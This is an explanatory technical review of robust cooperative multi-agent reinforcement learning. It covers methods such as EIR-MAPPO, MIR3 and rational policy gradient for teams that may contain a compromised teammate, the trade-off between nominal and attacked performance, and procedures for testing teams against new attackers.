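In a simple game, an agent chooses each round whether to work with its partner or alone. Joint work earns 10 with a loyal partner and 0 with a traitor, while solo work always earns 4. If the partner is a traitor with probability $p$, joint work earns $10(1-p)$ on average, so in a single round it is the better choice when $p$ is below 0.6.

Now let the game last ten rounds, with $p = 0.2$. Always working jointly earns 80 on average, and always working alone earns 40. An agent that works jointly until the first failure, and alone after that, earns 100 with a loyal partner and 36 with a traitor that fails every time, for an average of 87.2. Knowing the partner's type from the start would raise the average only to 88.

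That rule works because a single failure is proof of treachery. If a loyal partner also fails by accident in 5% of rounds, the ranking changes:

| Rule | Loyal partner never fails | Loyal partner fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always solo | 40 | 40 |
| Always joint | 80 | 76 |
| Joint until the first failure, then solo | 87.2 | 74.5 |
| Joint, switching to solo only if the first two rounds both fail | 86.4 | 82.3 |

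When loyal partners can fail by accident, dropping the partner after one failure is worse than never dropping it, because the agent abandons loyal partners too often. One failure in the first round raises the probability that the partner is a traitor to 83%, but the remaining rounds are valuable enough to justify another try. A second failure raises the probability to 99%.

Under the more patient rule, one success counts as proof of loyalty, which is valid only if a traitor fails every time. A traitor that knows the rule can cooperate once and then fail nine times, which leaves the team with 10. Good inference therefore depends on a realistic model of the traitor's behavior, including how it would respond to the inference itself.

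### How EIR-MAPPO trains

EIR-MAPPO (ex interim robust MAPPO) learns this model by training an attacker alongside the team. It adds a belief network and an attacker to MAPPO:

1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws the type vector. Half the episodes have no traitor. In the rest there is one, which is equally likely to be any member.
2. At each step, every agent's belief network reads the agent's latest observation and updates its estimate of who is compromised.
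3. Each loyal agent chooses an action from its policy $\pi(a^i \mid H^i, b^i)$, which takes the belief as an input. The attacker chooses the traitor's action.
4. After most batches of episodes, only the attacker learns. After every fifth batch, or every tenth in the smallest task, the critic, the defenders' policies and the belief network learn too.

Under this prior, a loyal agent in a team of four should start with a 57% belief that nobody is compromised and a 14% belief that any given teammate is.

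Exact Bayesian updating would require the other agents' policies, which a deployed agent doesn't have. The belief network replaces that calculation. It is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that carries a summary of past observations from step to step. The simulator knows the true types, so the network can train on labelled examples by minimising the cross-entropy

$$-\,\theta \log p_\xi(\theta \mid H^i) - (1-\theta)\log\big(1 - p_\xi(\theta \mid H^i)\big),$$

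where $\xi$ stands for its weights. Giving a real traitor a probability of 50% costs 0.69, while giving it 1% costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The critic estimates the return from the actions actually taken, given agent $i$'s belief. Its target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q^i(s', \bar{\mathbf{a}}', b'^i),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{a}}'$ includes the traitor's next action and $b'^i$ is the updated belief. The value of an action therefore includes what the agent will learn from its result, as it does when the agent in the ten-round game tries joint work a second time.

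The type of agent $i$ determines which policy learns from its actions:

$$\nabla J^i_{\text{defender}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta^i)\, \nabla \log \pi(a^i \mid H^i, b^i)\; Q^i\big],$$

$$\nabla J^i_{\text{attacker}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\theta^i\, \nabla \log \hat\pi(\hat a^i \mid H^i, \theta)\; Q^i\big].$$

If agent $i$ is loyal, $\theta^i = 0$, so the attacker's gradient is zero and the defender's policy moves towards actions with high critic values. If the agent is compromised, the defender's gradient is zero and the attacker's policy moves towards actions with low critic values.

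The wind game from the section on RARL shows why the attacker learns faster. When the robot and the adversary take turns making small updates, they circle the equilibrium. If the adversary instead finds its best reply before each of the robot's small steps, a robot that leans north more than half the time meets a south wind and leans north less often. The reverse happens when it leans north less than half the time, so the robot moves towards the even mixture and then stays within one step of it.

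Li and colleagues found that giving the attacker more batches worked better than raising its learning rate, which in theory would have the same effect but made training unstable in some tasks. For single robots, Tessler and colleagues had found it more effective to update the agent more often than the adversary, at a ratio of ten to one, so the ratio probably needs tuning for each task.

### The experiments

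Li and colleagues tested EIR-MAPPO in three environments. In a matrix game, two agents play 100 rounds and have to choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. In Level-Based Foraging, four agents collect food on a 12-by-12 grid. In SMAC, four marines fight three, so the sides are even if one of the four turns traitor.

The baselines were MADDPG, M3DDPG, plain MAPPO, and RMAAC, a method designed for corrupted observations. There was also EAR-MAPPO, an ex ante version of the new method without the belief network, and an idealised version that received the true types. Li and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and then attacked each team member in turn. That makes 10 attacks of each kind in the matrix game and 20 in each of the others. There were four kinds of attack:

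- A newly trained attacker controlled one member of the frozen team and tried to minimise its reward.
- One member acted at random.
- Adversarial noise of three different strengths distorted one member's observations.
- An attacker trained against a different method's team controlled one member.

Against newly trained attackers, EIR-MAPPO came close to the maximum reward possible under attack in all three environments and did about as well as the version that knew the true types. With no attacker, it did about as well as plain MAPPO. Averaged over the attacks, it beat the baselines by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in Level-Based Foraging and 25.45% in SMAC.

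All three tasks let loyal agents do reasonably well without the traitor. In the matrix game, an agent can average 50 out of 100 by randomising, whatever its partner does. In Level-Based Foraging, Li and colleagues turned off collisions, so a traitor couldn't block its teammates. In SMAC, units can't attack their allies, so a traitor can do harm mainly by withholding its help and misleading the others. The results are good evidence that a team can learn not to be misled by one member, but they don't cover a traitor that physically obstructs its teammates.

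The comparison with EAR-MAPPO does not separate the effect of beliefs from the effect of memory. The published settings give both methods an actor without memory, so the belief network seems to be the only part of EIR-MAPPO that carries information from one step to the next. Removing it removes the agent's memory as well as its beliefs. The strong results of the version given the true types suggest that knowing who is hostile helps. But a recurrent actor trained on the same mixture of loyal and attacked episodes might learn to use that information without a separate belief network. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* studies this kind of implicit learning with loyal partners. A recurrent version of EAR-MAPPO would be the natural baseline for settings where teammates may be traitors.

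EIR-MAPPO may also have room to improve. It shares one set of weights among agents and uses two standard MAPPO techniques, generalised advantage estimation and PopArt, which rescales value estimates. In their large empirical study, Li, Mao and colleagues found that all three choices can reduce robustness.

### What happened in the SMAC battles

The example battles that Li and colleagues describe give some idea of why the methods differ. Good players of these small battles use focused fire, in which the units attack one enemy at a time, and kiting, in which a unit steps out of the enemy's range so that the enemy has to chase it instead of shooting.

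A traitor could easily mislead the teams trained with MADDPG and M3DDPG. In one battle, the traitor moved down the map and two loyal marines followed it, leaving the third to face all three enemies alone. The MAPPO and RMAAC teams had not mastered either technique.

EAR-MAPPO's marines sometimes kited, but they split their fire between two enemies. The traitor could also exploit their kiting. In one case it advanced, and two marines at half health fell back as they would for a loyal ally coming to cover them. That exposed another marine with little health left, and the enemy killed it immediately.

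EIR-MAPPO's marines used both techniques despite the traitor. Two marines with little health retreated while a healthier one moved forward to shield them, and the team concentrated its fire. The version given the true types behaved the same way. These are a few selected battles, so they illustrate the scores but can't show how often each pattern occurred.

### What the proofs cover

Li and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, an ex interim policy weakly dominates an ex ante one against the worst attacker, meaning that its value is at least as high for every type vector. Their argument is that if beliefs converge to the true types, an agent that plays optimally for its beliefs ends up playing optimally for the true types, and no other policy can do better.

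The theorem has little bearing on short episodes. In SMAC, Li and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.95$, so rewards after the first 60 steps have less than 5% of the total weight. An agent that identifies the traitor only after 60 steps therefore gains almost no discounted return. The harm the traitor does before the others respond is what matters in practice, and the theorem doesn't address it.

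The proof also requires every possible type vector to have a non-zero prior. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, and EIR-MAPPO's training prior assigns zero probability to every case with two traitors. A neural network doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so it might still assign some probability to two traitors, but its training doesn't prepare it to do so.

Beliefs converge to the truth only if the types eventually produce different observations, which the theorem's stated conditions don't guarantee. In SMAC, for instance, a distant deserter looks the same to an agent as a dead unit. A traitor that copies a loyal member perfectly is also impossible to detect. It does no harm while it behaves this way, but the others continue to rely on it.

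A teammate's type may change, even if it is detectable. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) notes that work modelling robust teams as Bayesian games assumes fixed types. If a loyal member comes under hostile control halfway through an episode, its good record makes the others slow to react. In the earlier example of useful and wasted moves, two wasted moves at the start raise the probability of a traitor above 0.6, but after ten useful moves it takes five wasted moves. Xing and colleagues mention a remedy from ad hoc teamwork, a detector that tracks changes in a partner's pattern of behaviour.

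The convergence proof for the training algorithm rests on conditions that the experiments don't meet or that nobody has checked:

| Assumption | In the published experiments |
|---|---|
| The defenders' learning rate becomes negligible compared with the attacker's | The two rates are fixed and equal, and the attacker gets five or ten times as many updates |
| The critic learns faster than both policies | In the pseudo-code, the critic updates less often than the attacker |
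| Every combination of state, action and type recurs without limit | Training uses a limited number of sampled episodes |
| A globally stable ex interim equilibrium exists | Li and colleagues assume this without showing it for any of the three tasks |

The last assumption is especially strong because it includes much of what a convergence proof would need to establish. Li and colleagues acknowledge that proving convergence without restrictive assumptions is an open problem. The evidence for EIR-MAPPO is therefore mostly experimental.

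### Feigned loyalty

In the ten-round game, a traitor facing the rule "joint until the first failure" does most harm by failing immediately. This changes if the last round matters more than the others. Let the last round's payoffs be $m$ times as large. A traitor that fails in round 1 leaves the team with eight ordinary rounds of solo work and one large one, for a total of $32 + 4m$. A traitor that cooperates until the last round and then fails leaves it with 90. Feigning loyalty does more harm when

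$$90 < 32 + 4m, \quad\text{or}\quad m > 14.5.$$

Nine successful rounds are then no evidence of loyalty, because loyal partners and traitors both produce them. An agent that accounts for this enters the last round still assigning a 20% probability that its partner is a traitor, the same as at the start. A belief network trained only against traitors that fail early would instead put that probability close to zero.

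With a 20% chance of a traitor, joint work is still the best choice in the last round, and the team has to accept the risk. When a traitor is more likely, randomising can help. Suppose $p = 0.7$ and $m = 29$, and the agent works jointly through the first nine rounds unless its partner fails. In the last round, always trusting a partner with a clean record earns 177 on average, and never trusting it earns 165.4. Trusting it with probability 1/2 earns 191.5, because the traitor then gains nothing by waiting.

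Learned attackers do discover this tactic. In Savcı's resource game, exploiters facing defenders that punished early claims hid until the last quarter of the episode. EIR-MAPPO's training attackers had less reason to wait in SMAC, because with $\gamma = 0.95$ the harm they could do 60 steps later counted for less than 5% of its full value. For the test attackers, which used $\gamma = 0.99$, it counted for about 55%. A designer who expects attackers to wait could train against attackers with $\gamma = 0.99$ too, and add a few scripted ones that cooperate until a critical moment. The same problem is central to hidden-role games such as Avalon.

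Identifying the compromised teammate may not be enough either. Sun and Wang prove that an attacker can, by holding back, keep a team that learns after deployment from discovering which choices are dangerous, even if the team knows which member is compromised.

### When the prior is wrong

EIR-MAPPO's agents train with a traitor in half their episodes. If traitors are much rarer in deployment, the agents will overestimate the chance of a traitor. The designer could correct for this by rescaling the belief network's odds. If the odds of a traitor were 1 to 1 in training and are 1 to 19 in deployment, dividing the network's odds by 19 turns a 90% belief into 32%. The policy already takes the belief as an input, so it may not need retraining, but the correction would have to be tested on a trained team.

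A designer who doesn't know the real odds needs a different objective. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* trains for the worst possible prior. In one round of the joint-or-solo game, this means always working alone, which guarantees 4. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) uses minimax regret in team games where the distribution of types is uncertain. Regret is the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy for the true situation would have earned. If the agent works jointly with probability $x$, its regret is $6(1-x)$ with a loyal partner and $4x$ with a traitor. Minimax regret chooses $x = 0.6$, which minimizes the larger of the two regrets by making both equal 2.4.

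The worst-case prior leads the agent to give up joint work, while minimax regret leads it to work jointly 60% of the time. Neither is right in general, but minimax regret fits better when most partners are loyal and losing their cooperation does real harm. Even a rough estimate of the prior can be enough to decide whether to work jointly. If the chance of a traitor is somewhere between 5% and 35%, joint work is the best choice throughout that range.

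### Detection without adaptation, and adaptation without detection

Some later work separates the two halves of EIR-MAPPO. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) adds a detector to an existing team of agents that control traffic signals and communicate with one another. The detector combines patterns in each agent's behaviour with statistics on the trust the communication network assigns to that agent.

Murimi measures accuracy by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen loyal one. On a grid of 25 agents, the combined detector reached 0.843 when an attack corrupted the observations of 10% of them. A version that used only behaviour patterns reached 0.917 against a coordinated attack. On a grid of 100 agents, the combined detector reached 0.982 whether the compromised agents repeated a fixed action or coordinated.

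These scores are good enough to guide an inspection but not to justify disconnecting agents automatically. A typical compromised agent has about three or four loyal agents ranked above it on the smaller grid, where the score is 0.843, and one or two on the larger grid, where it is 0.982. The detector is also a diagnostic tool added after training, so the remaining agents still need a policy that can use its warnings.

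Sun and Wang's algorithm instead adapts to a hidden attacker over many episodes without a prior and without estimating who is compromised. It predicts only how the team's planned actions affect rewards and the next state. If the same members stay compromised, their influence is another unknown part of the environment.

Even for a ten-step task with one state and two agents with two actions each, the algorithm's bound on return regret becomes better than the trivial one only after about 700 million episodes. Such bounds are usually very loose, so the algorithm might learn much faster in practice. EIR-MAPPO's agents, by contrast, learn in a simulator and can then respond to a traitor within a single episode, provided it resembles the attackers they trained against.

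## How much ordinary teamwork is given up

Most episodes in most deployments will contain no traitor, so a robust team also has to do well when every member is loyal. The cost of robustness is the nominal return the team gives up, and the gain is the extra return it earns under attack. For an ordinary team $\pi_0$ and a robust team $\pi_r$,

$$C = J(\pi_0) - J(\pi_r), \qquad G = J_{\text{att}}(\pi_r) - J_{\text{att}}(\pi_0),$$

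where $J$ is the nominal return and $J_{\text{att}}$ is the return under a stated attack. If that attack happens in a share $p$ of episodes, the robust team earns more on average when $pG > (1-p)C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{C+G}.$$

In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, training against one learned attacker (RARL) lowered the average win rate without an attack from 95.3% to 87.4% and raised it under attack from 32.4% to 57.7%. With a loss of 7.9 points and a gain of 25.3, this training improves the overall win rate only if more than about 24% of battles involve an attack. Training against a population of attackers (RAP) lowered the win rate by 1.6 points without an attack and raised it by 37.3 under attack, which reduces that threshold to 4%.

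The threshold depends on the attack used to measure $G$. If the attack is so strong that both teams lose every battle, $G$ is zero, and no loss of ordinary teamwork is justified.

### Published scores

The table compares each robust method with the ordinary algorithm it builds on. The ROMANCE and WALL figures are average win rates over the same six SMAC maps.

| Method and experiment | Nominal: ordinary → robust | Attacked: ordinary → robust | Attack |
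|---|---|---|---|
| ROMANCE, in its own experiments | 95.3% → 96.2% | 32.4% → 83.1% | ROMANCE's attackers |
| ROMANCE, in the WALL experiments | 98.7% → 97.0% | 39.4% → 59.1% | Wolfpack |
| WALL, in its own experiments | 98.7% → 99.4% | 39.4% → 93.4% | Wolfpack |
| IBAL, in its own experiments | Higher than the baselines (on SMACv2) | 6% → 86% (on SMAC) | Interaction-breaking |
| EIR-MAPPO, in its own experiments | About the same as MAPPO | 25.45% above the baselines (on SMAC) | Average over several attacks on one member |

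These rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the attacks differ in strength and duration, and ROMANCE, WALL and IBAL each have a row where they face the kind of attack they trained against. EIR-MAPPO also builds on a different algorithm. The only SMAC map it was tested on has more loyal agents than enemies, so a small loss of teamwork might not show up in the results.

ROMANCE appears to gain 0.9 points in one experiment and lose 1.7 in the other. The difference comes mostly from the baseline. On the 1c3s5z map, plain QMIX won 88.8% of battles and ROMANCE won 93.9% in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, QMIX won 99.1% on the same map and ROMANCE won 96.5%. An apparent gain from adversarial training may therefore mean only that the ordinary team had room to improve.

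Yuan and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that such gains occur because random attacks or weak attackers make the team explore more. Their significance tests suggest that the effect is small for ROMANCE. Without attacks, plain QMIX did significantly better than ROMANCE on one map and significantly worse on another, with no clear difference on the remaining four.

Several other methods also do little harm to ordinary teamwork. Teams trained on random attacks won slightly more unattacked battles than plain QMIX in both the ROMANCE and WALL experiments, with a win rate of 96.4% in the ROMANCE experiments. Teams trained with ERNIE, which penalises policies for reacting sharply to small changes, won 99.1% in the WALL experiments. RAP and RARL did worse there, with 94.7% and 92.5%.

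SMACv2 leaves more room for gains, because it varies the units and starting positions between battles and ordinary teams win less often. According to *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, IBAL did better than the baselines there even without an attack. A team trained with its members separated may be better prepared for unfamiliar formations.

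### Where the loss comes from

Some of the loss in teamwork comes from training agents with too many adversarial teammates. Agents trained this way stay cautious even when all their teammates are cooperative, as in Phan and colleagues' factory experiments.

Teamwork can also be lost when a task lets agents choose between working with a partner and working alone, as in the joint-or-solo game of the previous section. In Level-Based Foraging, an agent that doubts its partners would collect the small items it can load by itself and leave the large ones. StarCraft battles probably understate this loss, since a marine that fights alone usually dies. The small nominal losses in the table are therefore weak evidence about tasks where working alone is a viable option.

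Training under attack also leaves less time to learn ordinary teamwork. The experiments in the table reduce this loss in two ways. In the WALL and IBAL experiments, every robust team started from a QMIX team that had already trained for a million steps without attacks. ROMANCE and WALL also limit the number of attack steps in a battle, so much of each training battle is still ordinary play. A teammate that stays hostile throughout leaves much less time for ordinary practice.

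Finally, adding an attacker makes optimisation harder, and some training runs fail. On 1c3s5z in the WALL experiments, RARL averaged 84.0% without an attack, with a standard deviation of 33.7 points across five runs. Four runs at about 99% and one at about 24% would produce almost exactly these numbers. If that is what happened, the lower average is due more to one failed run than to general caution, and a designer could avoid most of the loss by training several teams and keeping the best.

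Perturbations inside the critic can also prevent agents from learning to cooperate. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* reports that M3DDPG could not learn the cooperative tasks when its perturbation was large, because the critic could no longer evaluate the current situation. The experiments had to use perturbations of only 0.003 in StarCraft and 0.001 in a robot task.

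### Choosing the share of attacked episodes

Mixing loyal and attacked episodes in training gives direct control over this trade-off. With $w$ for the share of attacked episodes, the objective is

$$J_w(\pi) = (1-w)\,J(\pi) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} J_\theta(\pi, \hat\pi)\Big],$$

where $q$ gives the probability of each type vector with at least one compromised member. Ordinary training has $w = 0$. EIR-MAPPO uses $w = 0.5$.

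If $w$ equals the real chance of compromise, $q$ is accurate and real attackers are as damaging as possible, $J_w$ is the return the team should expect in deployment. But setting $w$ to the real chance often gives too little practice. At a chance of 1%, only one training episode in a hundred contains an attack, and the defenders may never learn to handle it. It is safer to treat $w$ as a training setting and to use the chance of compromise, $p$, when choosing among finished teams:

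1. Estimate $p$, with a low and a high value as well as a best guess. If each of five members is independently compromised in 1% of episodes, at least one is compromised in about 4.9%.
2. Train teams at several values of $w$, such as 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, with several runs at each.
3. Freeze the teams and measure each one's nominal return and its return under the same kinds of attack.
4. Compute $(1-p)J + pJ_{\text{att}}$ for each team at all three values of $p$.
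5. Discard any team whose nominal return is too low for the job, and take the best of the rest at the best guess for $p$. If the low and high values favour different teams, choose the one whose worst shortfall is smallest.

Suppose the results are as follows:

| Share of attacked episodes in training | Nominal win rate | Attacked win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 85% |

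Moving from the first team to the second loses 2 points and gains 35, so it is worthwhile when $p$ exceeds 5.4%. Moving from the second to the third loses 6 and gains 10, so it is worthwhile only when $p$ exceeds 37.5%. A designer who thinks $p$ is between 10% and 30% can choose the second team without a more precise estimate.

How much nominal return a team loses at a given $w$ also depends on whether the defenders can tell episodes with a traitor from those without one. A team with memory can start by cooperating and become cautious only after a teammate behaves suspiciously, so it loses nominal return mainly when a loyal teammate happens to look suspicious. This is a likely reason EIR-MAPPO showed no clear loss even though half its training episodes contained a traitor.

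### Penalising dependence on history

MIR3, the method from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, tries to avoid the cost by training without attackers. It penalises the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions:

$$I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t) = H(\mathbf{a}_t) - H(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t).$$

Here $H(\mathbf{a}_t)$ is the entropy of the team's actions overall, and $H(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{h}_t)$ is the entropy that remains once the histories are known. The difference is zero if the agents' actions don't depend on the histories. In practice, a separate network estimates an upper bound on this quantity for each agent, and the algorithm subtracts the sum of these bounds from the team's reward. Any cooperative algorithm can then train on the new reward.

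For example, suppose a teammate signals left or right equally often, and an agent can either follow the signal or always take a safe third action. Following the signal carries $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, of mutual information, while the safe action carries none. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, following the signal is better only if it earns more than $0.69\lambda$ above what the safe action earns. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from relying on teammates when the benefit is small.

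The theoretical case is a bound:

$$J_{\text{both}}(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t - \lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t)\big].$$

The left side adds the team's nominal value to its average value against worst-case attackers, taken over all type vectors with at least one traitor. Both values include a bonus for random actions. The expectation on the right is over ordinary episodes only. The proof assumes that the worst attacker's preferences are the exact opposite of a loyal agent's, so the attacker is unlikely to take actions a loyal agent favours. It also assumes that every history is equally likely when averaged over all the attacks. The entropy terms then combine into $-I$.

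The paper acknowledges that the assumption about histories may not hold and that the bound can be loose. A more serious weakness is that the proof drops the expected reward under attack, which is valid only if that reward can't be negative. The bound therefore contains no measure of how well the team does under attack. Two policies with the same nominal reward and mutual information get the same bound, even if only one of them fails when a teammate becomes adversarial.

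The case for MIR3 therefore rests mainly on its experiments. They covered six SMAC tasks and a rendezvous task in which ten robots must gather. After training, a new attacker learned to control one member of each frozen team. MIR3 was more robust than M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and RoM-Q in all six SMAC tasks, and its performance without an attacker did not drop. The comparison did not include ROMANCE or EIR-MAPPO.

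In the simulated rendezvous task, MADDPG's robots had learned to gather tightly and wait for latecomers, so a traitor that stayed away could keep them waiting forever. Robots trained with MIR3 chased the traitor, although they had never encountered one before. The real robots did not chase it, but they still gathered without being misled.

MIR3 also added little computation. In rendezvous, a training epoch took 0.63 seconds, compared with 0.61 for plain MADDPG and 1.57 to 2.82 for the other robust methods.

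On the map where four marines fight three, values of the weight $\lambda$ up to 0.0005 made the team more robust and slightly improved its nominal performance, but larger values made both collapse. The size of the penalty may explain this. Each marine has nine actions, so its mutual information is at most $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, per step. Over 50 steps, four marines can lose at most about 0.2 to the penalty at $\lambda = 0.0005$, but up to 44 at $\lambda = 0.1$. Winning teams in SMAC usually earn a return of about 20, so at the higher value a team that ignores everything can score higher after the penalty than one that wins.

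Another objection is that the penalty doesn't distinguish between sources of information. It penalizes reacting to an enemy's position as much as reacting to a teammate's, although only the teammate may be a traitor. By the paper's own account, MIR3 may also be less effective than direct training against attackers when only a few kinds of attack are possible. This is roughly the case for a designer who expects at most one traitor in a small team.

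### Attackers that must stay rational

An attacker can also stop the team from learning anything. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call the problem self-sabotage: in a game with a shared reward, an agent trained to lower its partner's reward learns to ruin its own as well. They illustrate it with a game of this kind, in which the learner picks the row, its partner picks the column, and both receive the number shown:

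| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary attacker always picks E. The learner then gets −1 whichever row it picks, so it learns nothing about coordinating.

Lauffer and colleagues require the attacker to be rational, which means that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy its partner might play:

$$\min_{\hat\pi} J(\pi, \hat\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\pi \in \text{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'.$$

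$\text{BR}(\pi')$ is the set of policies that earn the most when paired with $\pi'$. E is never a best response, so the attacker can't use it. The attacker can still answer A with D, because D is a best response to B. The learner's best defence is to play A and B with equal probability, which guarantees an average of 0.5 against any rational partner.

Checking this constraint directly is impractical, so their method, rational policy gradient (RPG), gives the attacker a separate training partner called a manipulator. The attacker only ever tries to raise its own reward, while the manipulator chooses what kind of partner it learns to suit. One update works as follows:

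1. A copy of the attacker takes one or more learning steps towards a best response to the manipulator.
2. The updated copy plays with the victim, the agent under attack.
3. The manipulator changes its own policy so that the attacker's next learning steps would lower the victim's reward. It does this by following the gradient through those learning steps, a technique called opponent shaping.
4. The real attacker takes one learning step alongside the manipulator.

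The attacker also spends a small share of its training with the victim, so the victim's behaviour isn't completely unfamiliar. After training, the algorithm discards the manipulator.

In the kitchen game Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup, Lauffer and colleagues attacked a policy that had trained with copies of itself. The policy scored 240 with a copy and 4.6 with the rational attacker. It relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the attacker moved anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. Moving anticlockwise would also have worked if both cooks had done it, so training can fix this weakness.

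They also compared training methods in a version of STORM where neither agent could see the other's position. In this grid game, two agents collect coloured coins and earn a reward when they show each other the same colour. These are the victims' average rewards against three attackers. One of them, the regret attacker, looks for rational behaviour that another learned agent can handle but the victim can't.

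| Victim's training | Unconstrained attacker | Rational attacker | Rational regret attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against an unconstrained attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational attacker (RPG) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational regret attacker (RPG) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The second row is an extreme case of losing ordinary teamwork when training for robustness. The attacker prevented all reward during training, and the victim never learned to cooperate with anyone. Training with RPG avoided this and made the victim much better at handling the regret attacker.

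The first column shows why RPG does not model a traitor. A real traitor has no reason to stay rational in this sense, and every victim scored 0 against one. No training could have helped in STORM, because an agent can't earn anything if its partner refuses to collect coins. But many other tasks offer a safe alternative, and a team trained only against rational attackers has little reason to learn it. RPG is a better fit for cooperative partners that follow unfamiliar conventions.

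Taken literally, the rationality constraint can also allow sabotage. If one agent never collects coins, its partner earns 0 whatever it does, so every partner policy is a best response, including sabotage. The training procedure seems to avoid this, probably because an attacker learns nothing useful from such a manipulator. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that RPG converges to rational policies. RPG also needs large batches of experience, and using it to train two different policies at once took about three times as long as the same training without manipulators.

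### Guarantees or averages

The disagreement over how much teamwork to give up is partly about whether $p$ is meaningful for an attacker. Unlike a broken motor, an attacker can strike more often once attacks succeed. In the earlier example, if attacks occur in 2% of episodes regardless of the team, the ordinary team wins 96.8% of its battles and the team trained at $w = 0.2$ wins 95.6%. If the ordinary team's weakness leads to attacks in 10% of its episodes, that team wins only 92.2%, and the more robust team is better.

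Another argument for worst-case training is that a guaranteed minimum needs no estimate of $p$ and matters most when one failure is catastrophic. But none of the methods in the table of published scores guarantees a minimum win rate. Their scores under attack show only how the teams did against particular attackers.

Critics argue that worst-case training makes agents too cautious, and Yuan and colleagues attribute RARL's lower nominal scores to this caution. The StarCraft results only partly support this. RARL lost 6 to 8 points, but WALL lost nothing measurable despite training against a much more damaging attack. When the attack has a limited budget, the team still wins enough battles to learn from, but it won none against the unconstrained attacker in STORM.

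When failures are accidental and their rate is known, choosing the team by its weighted average is better. Against deliberate attackers, it seems safer to set a minimum nominal return and then choose the team with the highest return under attack among those that meet it. In the earlier example, a minimum of 95% selects the team trained at $w = 0.2$, whatever the value of $p$.

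## Testing against attackers the team has not met

Choosing a team by its return under attack works only if the test attacker is strong and new to the team. WALL, for example, withstood the Wolfpack attack it had trained against but failed against the team-splitting attack in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A test therefore needs attackers from several sources, including some trained against the finished team.

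### A test procedure

1. Freeze the team. Stop all learning and fix everything that affects its actions, such as belief networks and exploration settings. A policy that randomises should go on randomising.
2. Measure the nominal return over many episodes, and use it to define what counts as a failed episode.
3. Make one member at a time act at random, then remove one member at a time.
4. Train a new attacker for each seat, meaning each position in the team, with several random seeds and learning settings.
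5. Add attackers trained against other teams. Run them unchanged first, then continue their training against this team.
6. Change the number of traitors and the attack budget, including values slightly beyond the specification.
7. For each condition, rerun the most damaging attacker on fresh episodes, and report that result alongside the average.

For step 2, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, offer a useful definition. They study teams that fail although nobody attacks them, and count an episode as a failure if its return falls below

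$$\theta = \mu - k\sigma.$$

Here $\mu$ is the team's average return when nobody attacks it, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that return across episodes, and $k$ sets how bad an episode must be to count as a failure. They use $k = 2$ to describe a single team. To compare test methods, they instead set $\theta$ at a low quantile, which gives every team the same baseline failure rate. The tester can then count how many more episodes fall below $\theta$ under attack.

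The formula needs a graded return. If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, a team that wins 95% of its battles has a threshold of 0.51, so every loss counts as a failure. A team that wins 75% has a threshold of −0.12, so none of its losses count as failures.

The starting position also affects which failures a test exposes. Gross and colleagues look for positions where the agents' estimates of the best achievable return disagree, because agents trained on one shared reward should roughly agree. In most of the configurations they tried, running only those positions exposed more failures than random or genetic search did. The check requires each agent to estimate the team's return, so it does not suit QMIX, whose individual scores are not such estimates. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a related method, MADRID, which searches for varied situations where trained policies make strategic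 mistakes. Positions found by either method are good places to start an attack.

Training one attacker per seat is not enough, even though Step 4 takes most of the compute. If 60% of attacker runs get stuck in a weak strategy, five independent runs for the same seat will all get stuck about 8% of the time. Even with five runs per seat, a team of five therefore has about a one-in-three chance that at least one seat never gets a competent attacker. Runs with identical settings also tend to fail together, so it helps to vary the learning rate, the discount factor and the attacker's reward as well as the seed.

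### Why a trained attacker gives only an upper bound

The worst-case return of a frozen team $\pi$ is the minimum over all permitted attackers. Any particular attacker $\hat\pi_{\text{found}}$ does at most that much damage:

$$\min_{\hat\pi} J(\pi, \hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi, \hat\pi_{\text{found}}).$$

If the best attacker a tester can train reduces the team's win rate to 80%, the true worst case is 80% or lower. Training more attackers may lower this upper bound, but no number of failed attacks can guarantee that the team will win at least 80% of the time against every attacker. Comparing teams is also difficult, because a team that scores 80% against its own best-response attackers may be less robust than one that scores 70% if the first team's attackers learned poorly.

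Sampling error can instead make the team look weaker than it is. Suppose the team's true win rate is 80% against each of 25 attackers. If the tester runs 100 episodes with each, the lowest of the 25 measured win rates will be about 72% on average. Retesting the apparently strongest attacker on fresh episodes, as in step 7, removes this bias.

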